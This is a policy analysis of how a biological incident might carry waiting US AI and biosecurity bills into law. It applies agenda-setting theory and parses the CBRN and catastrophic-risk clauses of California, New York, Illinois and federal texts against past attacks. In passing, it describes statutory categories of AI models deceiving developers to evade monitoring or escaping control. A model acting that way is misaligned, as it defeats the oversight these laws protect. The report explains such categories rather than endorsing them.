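# Which AI and Biosecurity Bills Would a Biological Incident Carry into Law?

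## How an incident can carry a waiting bill into law

Several American states have passed laws on the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and members of Congress have drafted more. One danger these texts name is that an AI system could help someone make or release a biological weapon. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act), for instance, requires the largest AI developers to write safety protocols against severe risks. The New York State Senate's press release on the signing, *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (19 December 2025), lists help with bioweapons first among its examples. California and Illinois also have laws on advanced AI. The bills waiting in Congress include some on synthetic DNA and laboratory research as well as AI, and they lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless they become law first.

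Bills like these can wait for years, and a shock is one of the things that can end the wait. If police arrested someone who had extracted a toxin at home with advice from a chatbot, or if a worker carried an infection out of a high-containment laboratory, members of Congress would demand a response within days. Several drafts would already be on file, each with a sponsor ready to present it as the answer. Congress might pass one of them, a single clause of one, or nothing. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) treats adoption as a contest in which one idea wins out over its competitors and government formally makes it policy. The outcome depends on the incident, the bill, and who holds power in the legislature at the time.

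### The terms, and the stages of a bill

CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and describes weapons and the harms they cause. Drafters usually list the four together, so a clause on CBRN weapons covers a nerve agent or a stolen radioactive source as well as a pathogen.

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model trained with more computation than a statute's threshold, usually 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. The amount of computation is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A specialized model that a biologist trains on protein sequences would usually fall outside the definition, even if it could help an attacker.

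In this report, a biological incident is an attack, a foiled plot, an accidental release or a near miss involving a pathogen or toxin, with or without AI. The definition includes events that hurt nobody because a foiled plot can still alarm legislators. It includes events without AI because investigators may need weeks to learn whether the culprit used a chatbot, and Congress may act before then. It excludes natural outbreaks, although an accidental release could look like a natural outbreak for months.

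A draft can stand at any of six stages when the incident happens.

| Stage | What has happened | What can still stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion draft | A legislator or committee circulates a text for comment. It has no bill number. | Nobody introduces it. |
| Introduced | A legislator files the text, which receives a number and goes to a committee. | The committee never takes it up, the usual fate of a bill in Congress. |
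| Reported from committee | The committee votes to send the bill to the full chamber. | The chamber's leaders give it no floor time. |
| Passed | One chamber approves the bill, and then the other approves the same words. | The second chamber ignores or changes it, or the president or governor vetoes it. |
| Signed | The president or governor signs the bill, which makes it law. | A later statute or a court blocks it before its duties begin. |
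| In force | The date in the statute arrives and its duties apply. | Repeal, a court ruling, or preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. |

Sponsors can attach a bill's text to a larger bill, called its vehicle, so that it does not have to go through these steps alone. The best vehicles are must-pass bills, which Congress expects to enact every year, such as the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The Senate can also pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a recorded vote, but a single objection blocks it. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, reported that Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to try this in September 2026 with a bill that would require AI companies to control a "kill switch". So although a bill's stage is a fair record of the work people have put into it, it is a poor guide to how fast the bill could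 move.

### Kingdon's account

Explanations of why one waiting proposal moves and another does not usually start with John Kingdon's 1984 book, *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Kingdon, an American political scientist, studied health and transport policy in Washington, largely through documents and 240 interviews. He took his assumptions from the "garbage can" model of Michael Cohen, James March and Johan Olsen, who had studied how universities make decisions. *Kingdon's Multiple Streams Approach* (Cairney and Jones, 2016) lists these assumptions: anyone can frame a problem in many ways, few problems get attention, information is hard to gather and easy to manipulate, and people short of time choose before they are clear what they want.

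From this Kingdon concluded that people develop solutions more or less independently of current problems and then look for a problem to attach them to, as *Travelling Far and Wide* (Herweg, Zahariadis and Zohlnhöfer, 2022) summarizes his view. This reverses the usual account, in which a problem appears and government looks for a solution. He described three streams of activity that run through government separately and only sometimes meet.

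The problem stream consists of conditions that people may or may not come to regard as problems. Loose rules on the sale of synthetic DNA are a condition, and they become a problem when somebody persuades policymakers that government ought to act on them. Policymakers' attention may follow a change in an indicator, such as a count of laboratory accidents, or feedback from an existing program, or a crisis or disaster, which Kingdon called a focusing event. Even after a disaster, people can disagree about what the problem is. Herweg and colleagues give the example of COVID-19, which one could treat as a matter of public health, civil rights, the economy or globalization, and they add that more information does not remove this ambiguity. A biological incident such as a poisoning would be just as ambiguous. It could count as a failure of AI companies, DNA sellers, laboratory inspectors or the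 police, and each reading favors a different bill. The political scientist Åsa Knaggård called the people who fight over such readings "problem brokers."

Proposals develop among specialists such as civil servants, academics, researchers and interest groups. They float an idea, revise it after hearing objections and float it again, and over years other specialists and politicians get used to it. Kingdon called this "softening up", and he compared the mass of half-formed ideas to a primeval soup in which they collide and combine. A passage reproduced in *Garbage Can*, a set of University of Utah course notes, describes members introducing bills and making speeches, and drafters amending their texts in response to reactions. On this view, a bill that dies in committee may still have been useful, because the next version will look familiar.

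Most policy ideas do not last. Those that do tend to be technically feasible, affordable, and consistent with the values of specialists in the field, and they seem likely to be accepted by a majority of politicians. For example, a requirement that DNA sellers check their customers has to work in the sellers' software at a price they can afford before anyone will make it a priority.

Political conditions change on their own schedule. Elections change who controls the legislature and the executive, and interest groups support or oppose proposals. Politicians also form a sense of public opinion, which Kingdon called the national mood. The people in office may not want to act even when a problem is pressing and a proposal for solving it is sound.

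A policy window is a short period in which a recognized problem, a ready proposal and favorable politics come together. It can open because of a problem, when a crisis strikes or an indicator worsens sharply, or because of politics, when the government changes or the public mood shifts. A bill cannot open one by itself, however well drafted. Herweg and colleagues add that elected officials are very likely to act once they believe a problem threatens their re-election.

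Someone still has to connect the incident to a waiting bill. Kingdon calls this person a policy entrepreneur, someone inside or outside government who uses their time and standing to attach a prepared proposal to a problem when a window opens. Policy entrepreneurs can prepare for a window but cannot create one, and Cairney and Jones quote Kingdon's description of them as "surfers waiting for the big wave".

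Policy windows close quickly. The Commons Library, which publishes material for campaigners, summarizes Kingdon's reasons: the problem seems to have gone away, people conclude that nothing will happen, the crisis passes, key officials change, or no single alternative emerges. The last reason applies to a Congress with several overlapping drafts, where the window can close while sponsors each insist on their own bill. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) judge that most windows for major change close before anyone can use them.

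A policy window can open without an incident. The RAISE Act passed because of warnings. In their release, its sponsors refer to a "policy window" and cite an international panel of experts on possible biological attacks, but they name no attack that had happened. The sponsors also say that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions against the bill. This is the winning side's account, but it fits a law that was based on forecasts and passed by a friendly legislature.

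The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones dispute how much the years of preparation matter. In their theory of punctuated equilibrium, policy stays nearly still for long periods and then changes in bursts, when a rush of attention breaks up the arrangements among the people who normally handle a subject. Cairney and Jones explain that in Kingdon's account a proposal has to become acceptable slowly, while in Baumgartner and Jones's a radical change can succeed with little such preparation if it reaches a part of government less committed to existing policy. If a biological incident moved AI from the commerce committees to the armed services committees, for example, the result might be a bill that few people had seen a month earlier. Cairney and Jones do not treat the two accounts as mutually exclusive, and Kingdon's seems the safer guide for most bills, since bursts of that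 size are rare.

### Which events concentrate attention

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, to include disasters, powerful symbols and the personal experience of a single policymaker. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, later argued at length that this was too broad (Birkland, 2018). His own work started from earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and his 1997 book *After Disaster* compared the politics that followed them.

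Birkland defined a potential focusing event as one that is sudden and relatively rare. It can reasonably be called harmful or reveals the possibility of future harm, and the harm affects, or could affect, a definable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of the event at virtually the same time. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021), an article Birkland co-wrote, reproduces the definition in full.

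Some biological incidents meet more of these conditions than others. Letters containing spores, like the anthrax letters of 2001, meet all of them. A foiled plot can too, because the definition includes events that only suggest harm. A near miss in a laboratory or an AI company often fails the last condition, because officials or executives may know about it for months before the public does. By then the story is as much about the concealment as about the near miss. An infection that spreads from an unnoticed leak is not sudden, so it fails that condition.

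In a 2006 book on what governments learn from disasters, Birkland set pandemic influenza apart from the events he was studying because people can anticipate it. He wrote that public health problems become known slowly, as indicators accumulate. DeLeo and colleagues see a less sharp distinction, because the 2009 swine influenza pandemic and the 2014 Ebola epidemic grew so fast that they reached the agenda much as a sudden disaster would.

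To see where COVID-19 belonged, they counted mentions of five diseases from 1995 to 2020 in the *New York Times* and the *Congressional Record*, the transcript of what members say on the floor. They then estimated how strongly the number of cases drove the number of mentions, and considered the result alongside a case study of the pandemic's politics. They concluded that COVID-19 had a profound effect on both agendas but did not fit the definition, and that it had not led to much learning that would help with similar hazards. The article appeared in March 2021, about a year into the pandemic, which is early to judge what was learned.

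The definition includes the word "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will draw, and many disasters get a burst of news coverage but prompt little effort to change anything. Birkland reported in a 1998 article that most focusing events change which issues dominate their field and can lead interest groups to mobilize, some to expand the issue and others to contain it. These effects vary with the type of event and with how well the people who care about the subject have organized.

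An incident sometimes leads to a law that had been out of reach. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and the attacks of 11 September 2001 led to an overhaul of aviation security. School shootings, by contrast, seize attention each time but seldom lead to a change in policy. DeLeo and colleagues attribute this to conflict, because on a bitterly divided subject each side floods the debate with its own account of the problem to crowd out the other's. A biological incident could go the same way if it became a fight over gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, or over whether to regulate AI companies at all.

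On their reading of the research, an event has more influence when it is sudden and when it is severe or widespread. Its influence also depends on how people frame the problem and on the institutions that already govern the field. Kristin O'Donovan's work on floods adds that a single event tends not to open a policy window, which opens as experience accumulates, including that of neighboring jurisdictions. If she is right, the second or third biological incident in a few years would help a waiting bill more than the first.

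DeLeo and colleagues warn that a new law after a disaster is not evidence that anyone learned from the event, because many such laws only send money to existing institutions. Congress could likewise respond to a biological incident by funding public health laboratories without passing any of the waiting bills on AI and biosecurity.

### From attention to a vote

Kingdon set out to explain how subjects reach the agenda, but a subject can stay there for a long time without a decision. *Straightening the three streams* (Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer, 2015) therefore splits the process in two. First, a policy entrepreneur uses an open window to get a proposal onto the list of things government is about to decide. This opens a second window for the decision itself, and someone else then takes over the work.

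They call this person the political entrepreneur, someone in an elected leadership position, such as a minister or leading legislator, who need not have helped write the proposal. The political entrepreneur's job is to assemble a majority. *Alive and Kicking at 40*, by Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, describes how political entrepreneurs use concessions, package deals and manipulation to win over or get around veto actors, the people and bodies whose refusal would stop the bill.

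The 2015 article concerned parliamentary systems, where the government normally commands a majority, so its details do not apply directly to Washington. But the distinction it draws probably matters more there, because an American bill needs the approval of two chambers and a president, and 41 senators can usually hold it up. Even if an incident drew enormous attention, the decision window might never open because one committee chair did not want the bill.

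Bargaining also changes a bill's text. Zohlnhöfer and Herweg note that package deals and concessions leave policies ambiguous even after adoption. Cairney and Jones point to several studies in which government adopted a vague solution and left the details to a later round of policymaking, sometimes at another level of government. A bill can therefore pass after an incident with the clause that made it relevant to biological weapons reduced to a study or a voluntary standard.

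### Does the theory predict anything?

Kingdon's story is easy to tell about any law that has already passed, because one can always find a problem, a proposal, a majority and somebody who claims to have brought them together. In *Kingdon à la Carte*, Howlett, McConnell and Perl warn that mistaking a metaphor for a model holds back the development of testable theories. Birkland is candid in calling events only "potentially" focusing, but this concedes the problem, since his theory explains outcomes partly by the attention an event receives, which nobody knows beforehand.

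Reviews of the research support the critics on this. Cairney and Jones read 41 studies, most of them chosen as good examples by Nikolaos Zahariadis, the framework's leading advocate, and found that three tested hypotheses. In a wider review that Cairney and Jones draw on, Michael Jones and colleagues started with 1,933 publications since 2000 that cited Kingdon. They kept the 311 that applied his ideas, and found clearly stated hypotheses in 39. Of the 311, 88% were qualitative, mostly studies of single cases. Cairney and Jones blame the theory's convenience, because a researcher can read one book, or a couple of its chapters, and write a publishable case study without a codebook or a test. Cairney (2017) also complains in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that most scholars apply the approach superficially.

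The few tests are still informative. Michael Howlett, using quantitative data from Canada, found that routine windows, which follow regular events such as elections, are far more common than random ones. Scott Robinson and Warren Eller surveyed people who worked on preventing violence in Texas schools and found that the streams of problems and proposals were not separate there, because the same people took part in both. The same is probably true of biosecurity, which is a small field. An expert who explains an incident on television may well have helped draft a bill about it. Defenders of the framework answer that the separation is a device for analysis. Herweg and colleagues write that the streams need only flow "as if they are independent". This answers the objection but makes the framework harder to refute.

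The defenders have done more than this on prediction. Herweg, Huß and Zohlnhöfer derived falsifiable hypotheses, which their abstract presents as a reply to the charge that the framework yields none. According to Zohlnhöfer and Herweg, the central hypothesis is that an agenda change becomes more likely if a window opens, the streams are ready and a policy entrepreneur promotes the change. They count 645 articles that applied the framework between 2000 and 2022. They think better definitions and agreed measures of its concepts have answered part of the old criticism, but admit that scholars can still use the framework to tell stories.

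One law or one failure cannot settle a claim as modest as "more likely." Studies of windows that opened and led to nothing would help. Zahariadis did this for British Rail in 1996, following four political windows and two problem windows between 1974 and 1992, before privatization came in 1993. Such studies are rare, so the literature can support a reasoned judgment that one bill is better placed than another with much more confidence than it can support a probability that any bill will pass.

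### Five tests for a waiting bill

The tests that follow from this research are questions to ask about each bill once the facts of an incident are known. The literature does not assign them weights. The answers also can't be added up into a score, because on Kingdon's account the problem, proposal and politics must all be ready, and great strength in one does not make up for the absence of another.

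*Fit with the incident* comes from the struggle to define the problem. A bill fits if its sponsor could truthfully say that it would have applied to the event had it been in force. The event must therefore meet any harm threshold in the bill, meaning the number of casualties or amount of damage that a clause requires. A sponsor whose bill would have done nothing about the event has a weaker case than rival sponsors.

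The test of *readiness of the text* comes from the softening up. Cairney advises would-be policy entrepreneurs to have a feasible solution before attention turns to the problem, because afterwards it is too late to write one. Attention lasts for weeks, while drafting, objections and revision usually take years. A bill that has had a hearing, a committee vote or an earlier version is therefore readier than a discussion draft, although the bursts of policy change that Baumgartner and Jones describe are a reason not to rule out an undeveloped text.

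The decision window adds the test of *sponsors with power*. A bill meets it if a committee chair, a party leader or the White House would take the bill up. A bill's author may be a tireless policy entrepreneur and still lack the means to schedule a vote. Someone also has to trade concessions for votes, and only people in such positions have much to trade.

The test of *strength of opposition* draws on Kingdon's politics stream, Birkland's finding that some groups try to contain an issue after an event, and the veto actors in the later work. Instead of defeating a bill outright, opponents can reframe the incident, ask for a study first, or offer a weaker substitute. Their strength matters because, in a system where a bill can be blocked at many points, a determined minority can hold out until public attention fades.

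The test of *an available route and time* follows from how briefly windows stay open and from Howlett's finding that routine windows are the most common. It matters because a bill with enough support to pass still fails if Congress doesn't find time to vote on it. If an incident happens in the weeks before Congress finishes its annual defense bill, sponsors can try to attach their bill to it. If it happens after that, they may have to wait a year, and if a Congress has ended in the meantime, they must introduce their bill again. Senator Kennedy told Everett and Gold that an AI bill "would be impossible" before the November 2026 midterm elections and probably also in the lame-duck session, the weeks between the election and the new Congress. He was describing a Congress that was not responding to a biological incident.

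## Whether an incident meets a bill's CBRN clause

A bill covers a biological incident only if the facts match its wording. In the laws on frontier models, the relevant wording is in the definition of "catastrophic risk".

The other states followed California's definition of catastrophic risk, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the act, gives in full. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier developer, by building, storing, using or deploying a frontier model, will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. The first, in the CBRN clause, is giving "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a CBRN weapon. The other two are committing a cyberattack or serious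 crime without meaningful human oversight, and escaping the control of its developer or user.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. In March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced the original text (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The June 2025 text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), defines "critical harm". The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

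Illinois did the same in SB 315. The exclusions in the enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, match those in the definitions of its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill from before final passage. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the enacted definition as consistent with those of the other two states.

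Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are among the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in Congress on 23 July 2026 (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill follows the states' definition but changes the CBRN clause (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

| Element | California SB 53, RAISE Act as amended, Illinois SB 315 | RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 | Federal FRONTIER Act |
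|---|---|---|---|
| Term defined | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm | Catastrophic risk |
| Model | General-purpose, more than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing, or a model distilled from such a model for over $5 million | General-purpose, more than 10^26 operations |
| What must happen | The model provides expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon | Someone creates or uses a CBRN weapon | The model provides assistance that is not publicly available in developing or releasing a CBRN or cyber weapon |
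| Causal link | The developer's activity materially contributes to the harm | The developer's activity causes or materially enables the harm, with a further test if another person inflicts it | Same as the states |
| Deaths and serious injuries | More than 50 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Money | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property | At least $1 billion of damages to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property |
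| Lost share value | California and New York exclude it. Illinois's definitions have no such rule. | No rule | Excluded |
| Single incident | Required | Not required | Required |
| Exclusion for public information | Yes | No | Yes |
| Reportable events that need no injury | A model deceives its developer in a way that shows materially increased risk | Four kinds of event, if they give evidence of increased risk | Deception as in the states, theft or alteration of model weights, and loss of control |

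### Which developers and models

The definition covers the models of any frontier developer, meaning a person or company that has trained a frontier model or started to. The largest developers have extra duties, but catastrophic risk means the same thing for companies of any size. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), companies that only use, host or build on another company's model are not frontier developers. So if a poisoner used a study aid that a small firm had built on another company's frontier model, the clause would concern the company that made the model.

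A larger gap is small models trained on the output of large ones, a process called distillation. The resulting model may run on a single computer. The June 2025 text counted such a model as a frontier model if the computing for it cost more than $5 million. The current state definitions include the computation a developer uses to modify an existing model, but they have no rule for distillation, so a distilled model trained with less than 10^26 operations probably falls outside them. In its SB 53 findings, California's legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed. If investigators traced an attack to such a model, a sponsor could cite that finding in support of a new bill, but could not claim that SB 53 covered the attack.

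SB 53's whistleblower protections cover more models than the rest of the bill because they use a separate definition of catastrophic risk, which refers to "foundation models" instead of "frontier models". A foundation model is any model trained on broad data for general use, regardless of how much computation its training took. An employee of a frontier developer who works on safety incidents could therefore report a danger from one of the company's smaller models under these protections.

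### What the model must have done

None of these texts defines "expert-level". The term could mean that a specialist would have given the same advice, or that the advice lets a beginner do what normally takes an expert. If a chatbot supplies only undergraduate knowledge but keeps correcting a beginner's mistakes until the work succeeds, its help would meet the second reading but might not meet the first.

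The assistance must also concern the creation or release of a weapon. Help with choosing a victim, writing a threat or avoiding the police is probably not enough. None of the texts defines a CBRN weapon, but the word "weapon" seems to rule out accidents. If a laboratory worker caught an infection during legitimate research that a frontier model had helped to plan, that would be a biological incident to which the model might have contributed, but nobody would have created or released a weapon.

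The FRONTIER Act drops "expert-level" and covers "assistance that is not publicly available", so even simple help could count if the user could not have found it elsewhere. This removes the argument about expertise, but whether the clause applies would depend on what was already public. The bill also uses "development" where the states use "creation", which may cover work on a weapon that the plotter never finished.

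The CBRN clause in the June 2025 New York text was met if someone created or used a CBRN weapon and the developer's use, storage or release of the model caused or materially enabled the harm. The clause did not specify what kind of assistance the model had to give.

### How much the model must have contributed

Under the state laws and the FRONTIER Act, the developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the deaths, injuries or damage. The texts don't define the phrase. On an ordinary reading, the contribution must be more than trivial but need not be the sole or main cause, so an attacker's own skill would not put the event outside the definition. The hard cases would involve a trained attacker who used a chatbot to save some time, because investigators could read the conversations and still disagree about whether the advice had made any difference.

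The June 2025 text was stricter about harm inflicted by another person, which includes any attack. Such harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in it, and if a different design, better security or better safety protocols could reasonably have prevented or reduced it. The attacker's conduct also had to be "reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence" of what the developer did. Poisonings are a possible consequence of releasing a general-purpose chatbot, but few are a probable one. The amended law has no such test, although it still allows a large developer to argue that another person or factor was responsible.

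The definition requires the risk to be foreseeable, which should seldom be in dispute for biological weapons. SB 53's findings list biological attacks among the dangers that advanced AI could create. A developer whose framework has a threshold for biological risk would also struggle to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

### How large the harm must be

The count combines deaths and serious injuries, so 51 people are enough if some die and the rest are seriously hurt. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act gives the threshold as "50+", but exactly 50 would not be enough under the bill.

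None of these texts defines "serious injury." A court would surely treat illness as injury here, since biological weapons mostly cause illness and the clause would otherwise have little to do with them. It is less clear how ill a victim must be. SB 53 must be construed liberally to achieve its purposes, which favors counting more victims in California.

When measuring property damage, the states and the FRONTIER Act count both tangible and intangible property. California, New York and the FRONTIER Act exclude losses in equity value, such as a drop in share prices after an attack. Without this exclusion, almost any alarming event could exceed $1 billion through lost share value alone. Illinois's definitions don't include it, so a lawyer there might argue that lost share value counts.

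The harm must come from "a single incident", so harms from separate incidents cannot be added together. If one model helped three unconnected poisoners who each seriously injured 20 people, the total would be 60, but no single attack would exceed the threshold of 50. The June 2025 text had no such limit, although its threshold was higher, at 100. The texts do not define an incident, and a campaign by one group could be hard to classify. Because the phrase refers to an incident "involving a frontier model doing" one of the listed things, a court could treat one course of assistance as the incident and count all the attacks it made possible, or it could treat each attack as a separate incident.

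### When the information was already public

The state laws and the FRONTIER Act exclude from catastrophic risk any risk from information that a model outputs if the same information is publicly accessible "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. After an incident, a developer would probably invoke this exclusion first. Much of a chatbot's information about biology comes from textbooks and journals, so its developer could argue that the attacker could have found the same information in a library.

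The CBRN clause covers assistance, which often goes beyond the information covered by the exclusion. A model may choose the relevant facts from hundreds of papers, explain them to a beginner and work out why an attempt failed. Even if all the facts were public, the explanation of why this user's attempt failed would not be. Whether a scattered literature is "substantially similar" in form to a single organized answer is an open question. The exclusion is stronger where a plotter asked for something already published in one place than where the model worked through a problem with the plotter over weeks. A developer relying on the exclusion would also need to point to the public source, which officials might not want to discuss in open court.

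California's legislature added the exclusion late. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists it among changes made to address opponents' concerns. New York adopted the exclusion by amendment in March 2026. The amendment made New York's definition easier to meet in some ways, by lowering the number of casualties required and removing the test for attacks by another person. It also made the definition harder to meet in others, by adding the exclusion, the requirement of expert-level assistance and the single-incident rule.

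All the current texts contain two other exclusions. One is for lawful federal government activity, which would include lawful research on defenses against biological weapons. The other is for harm from a frontier model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

### A catastrophic risk and a reportable incident

A catastrophic risk is something that might happen. A critical safety incident is something that has happened, and a frontier developer must report it to a government office. California, New York and Illinois define four kinds:

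- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or removes them, and death or bodily injury results. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model.
- Harm results from the materialization of a catastrophic risk.
- A developer or user loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
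- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Suppose police arrest a plotter after a frontier model has given him expert-level help with a biological weapon that could have killed hundreds of people. The help is strong evidence of a catastrophic risk, because the definition requires only a risk of mass harm. Yet the plot fits none of the four kinds of critical safety incident, so the developer has no duty to report it as one. The plotter hurt nobody, and he used the model through an ordinary account, without access to the weights. He may have deceived the model about his purpose, but only a model's deception of its developer counts.

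The gap is at least partly deliberate. According to the California committee's analysis, amendments narrowed certain categories of critical safety incident to events that actually cause harm. SB 53's whistleblower section is also slightly wider on this point, since property damage is enough when someone steals or alters a model's weights.

An attack that caused harm below the threshold is harder to classify. If the plotter had released his weapon and killed five people, one could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized, because the definition requires a risk of harm to more than 50. One could also argue that the dangerous assistance had materialized and that the five deaths were harm resulting from it. The first reading fits the grammar better, but California's rule of liberal construction supports the second. A cautious developer might report either way, because failing to report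 carries a penalty.

New York's June 2025 text would have covered the foiled plot more easily. Its definition of "safety incident" included the critical failure of technical or administrative controls and the unauthorized use of a frontier model, if the event provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". If the plotter had used prompts to bypass the model's safeguards, or had used the model in ways the developer prohibited, the developer would probably have had to report the incident. New York replaced this definition with California's in March 2026.

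The FRONTIER Act falls between the two. It does not require injury for theft or alteration of weights or for loss of control, so it would cover a plotter who used stolen weights even if police caught him before he hurt anyone. It would not cover the same plotter if he used an ordinary account. The bill also allows an emergency order restricting a model when there is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as one that is present or impending. A foiled plot could meet that definition if the model would still give others the same help.

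The distinction limits what a sponsor can truthfully claim after a foiled plot. The sponsor could say that the bill would have required a large developer to assess and manage the risk the plot exposed. A claim that the government would have received a report of the plot would be false under the current state definitions, and true under the FRONTIER Act only in certain cases.

### Three past attacks against the threshold

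Three attacks illustrate how high the harm threshold is. None involved AI, so none would meet the definition of catastrophic risk. They are useful only for judging the harm threshold, assuming that a frontier model had given the attackers the necessary help.

In September and October 1984, members of a religious commune poisoned diners in The Dalles, Oregon, with salmonella. Thomas Török and colleagues identified 751 cases in a public health investigation published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 1997. Forty-five people were hospitalized and nobody died. The attack exceeded California's threshold about fifteen times over if every case was a serious injury, but fell six people short if only the hospital patients count. California's workplace safety code treats an injury that needs inpatient treatment as serious. That definition does not govern SB 53, but a court might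 borrow it. The cases also came in two waves over several weeks, so a court that treated the waves as separate incidents would count fewer injuries in each. Under the June 2025 New York text, the 45 hospital patients would have been less than half of the 100 required.

The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995 used a chemical weapon, which the same clause covers. The cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent on several trains in one morning, which makes it a single incident on any sensible reading. Twelve people died at the time, and others died later from their injuries. According to *Ataxia*, a 2000 report by Amy Smithson and Leslie-Anne Levy for the Stimson Center, hospitals saw 5,510 people, of whom 17 were in critical condition, 37 were severely ill and 984 were moderately ill. Counting only the critical and severe cases gives 54, just over California's threshold. The attack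 would have reached New York's earlier threshold of 100 only if some of the moderate cases also counted as serious injuries.

The 2001 anthrax letters would not meet SB 53's casualty threshold of 51 people. In 2002, Daniel Jernigan and colleagues at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention reported 22 cases, five of them fatal. That is less than half the threshold, even if all 22 victims count and the two rounds of mailing were one incident. The letters are among the clearest examples of a focusing event, but SB 53 could cover them only through its threshold for property damage.

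The letters contaminated postal facilities and offices, some of which stayed closed for years. *Total Decontamination Cost of the Anthrax Letter Attacks* (Schmitt and Zacchia, 2012) estimates a total of about $320 million from the available figures. SB 53 counts "damage to, or loss of, property" and does not mention cleanup. There is a good argument that cleaning a contaminated building counts, because the owner cannot use it until the work is done and the cost of repair is a common measure of damage. The argument is weaker for sampling and for moving workers elsewhere, which the total includes, because these are response costs that may arise even when a building turns out to be clean.

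The answer does not change the result, since the whole $320 million is about a third of SB 53's $1 billion threshold. SB 53 does not adjust that threshold for inflation, but the 2001 costs would be below it even if doubled to allow for higher prices.

A broader estimate could reach the threshold. The *Washington Post* reported in 2005 that an FBI document put the total damage above $1 billion. To use that figure under SB 53, a lawyer would have to show that more than $1 billion of the total was damage to property rather than lost business, emergency spending or medical costs. The June 2025 New York text would have made this easier, because "damages to rights in money or property" can more readily include money that people lost or had to spend.

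## Laws already signed, and what an incident would set off under them

If a frontier model contributed to a biological attack above the harm threshold in December 2026, its developer would have to report the incident to one state, California. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it has applied since January 2026. If the attack happened a month later, the developer would also have to report it to New York and Illinois, because New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws require developers to write and publish safety plans and to report incidents. Under each law, the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release or keep running.

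### Duties before anything happens

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places most of its duties on "large frontier developers", companies that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Each must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework that explains how it judges whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, reduces that risk, protects model weights and responds to critical safety incidents.

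SB 53 lists ten subjects for the framework but sets no standard for any of them. One company could treat a model as dangerous once it helps a beginner grow a pathogen, and another could wait until it helps a trained scientist make a pathogen more lethal. Both would comply as long as they described their approach and kept to it. A company may also rewrite its framework, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

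A developer must publish a transparency report with each new frontier model. In its report, a large developer must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. About every three months, a large developer must also send California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services (OES), a summary of any assessment of risks from its internal use of its models.

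After an attack, the company's published assessment of the model's biological risk would already be online, and reporters would find it within hours. It could also become evidence, because SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a company had written that its safeguards would stop a beginner from getting help with a toxin while its own tests showed otherwise, the state would have a case. If the tests had missed the danger, the company could rely on an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

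New York's duties are nearly the same. Its amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the ten subjects, while California requires a description only of how it "approaches" them. New York and Illinois also add a form of registration. From 1 January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement names the company's main owners and three people officials can contact, and the company pays a share of the cost of running the law.

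Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires an annual independent audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a note for the law firm Skadden, describes as a significant step beyond the other two laws. From 2028 a large developer must hire an auditor in which it has no financial interest, and it may not make the fee depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

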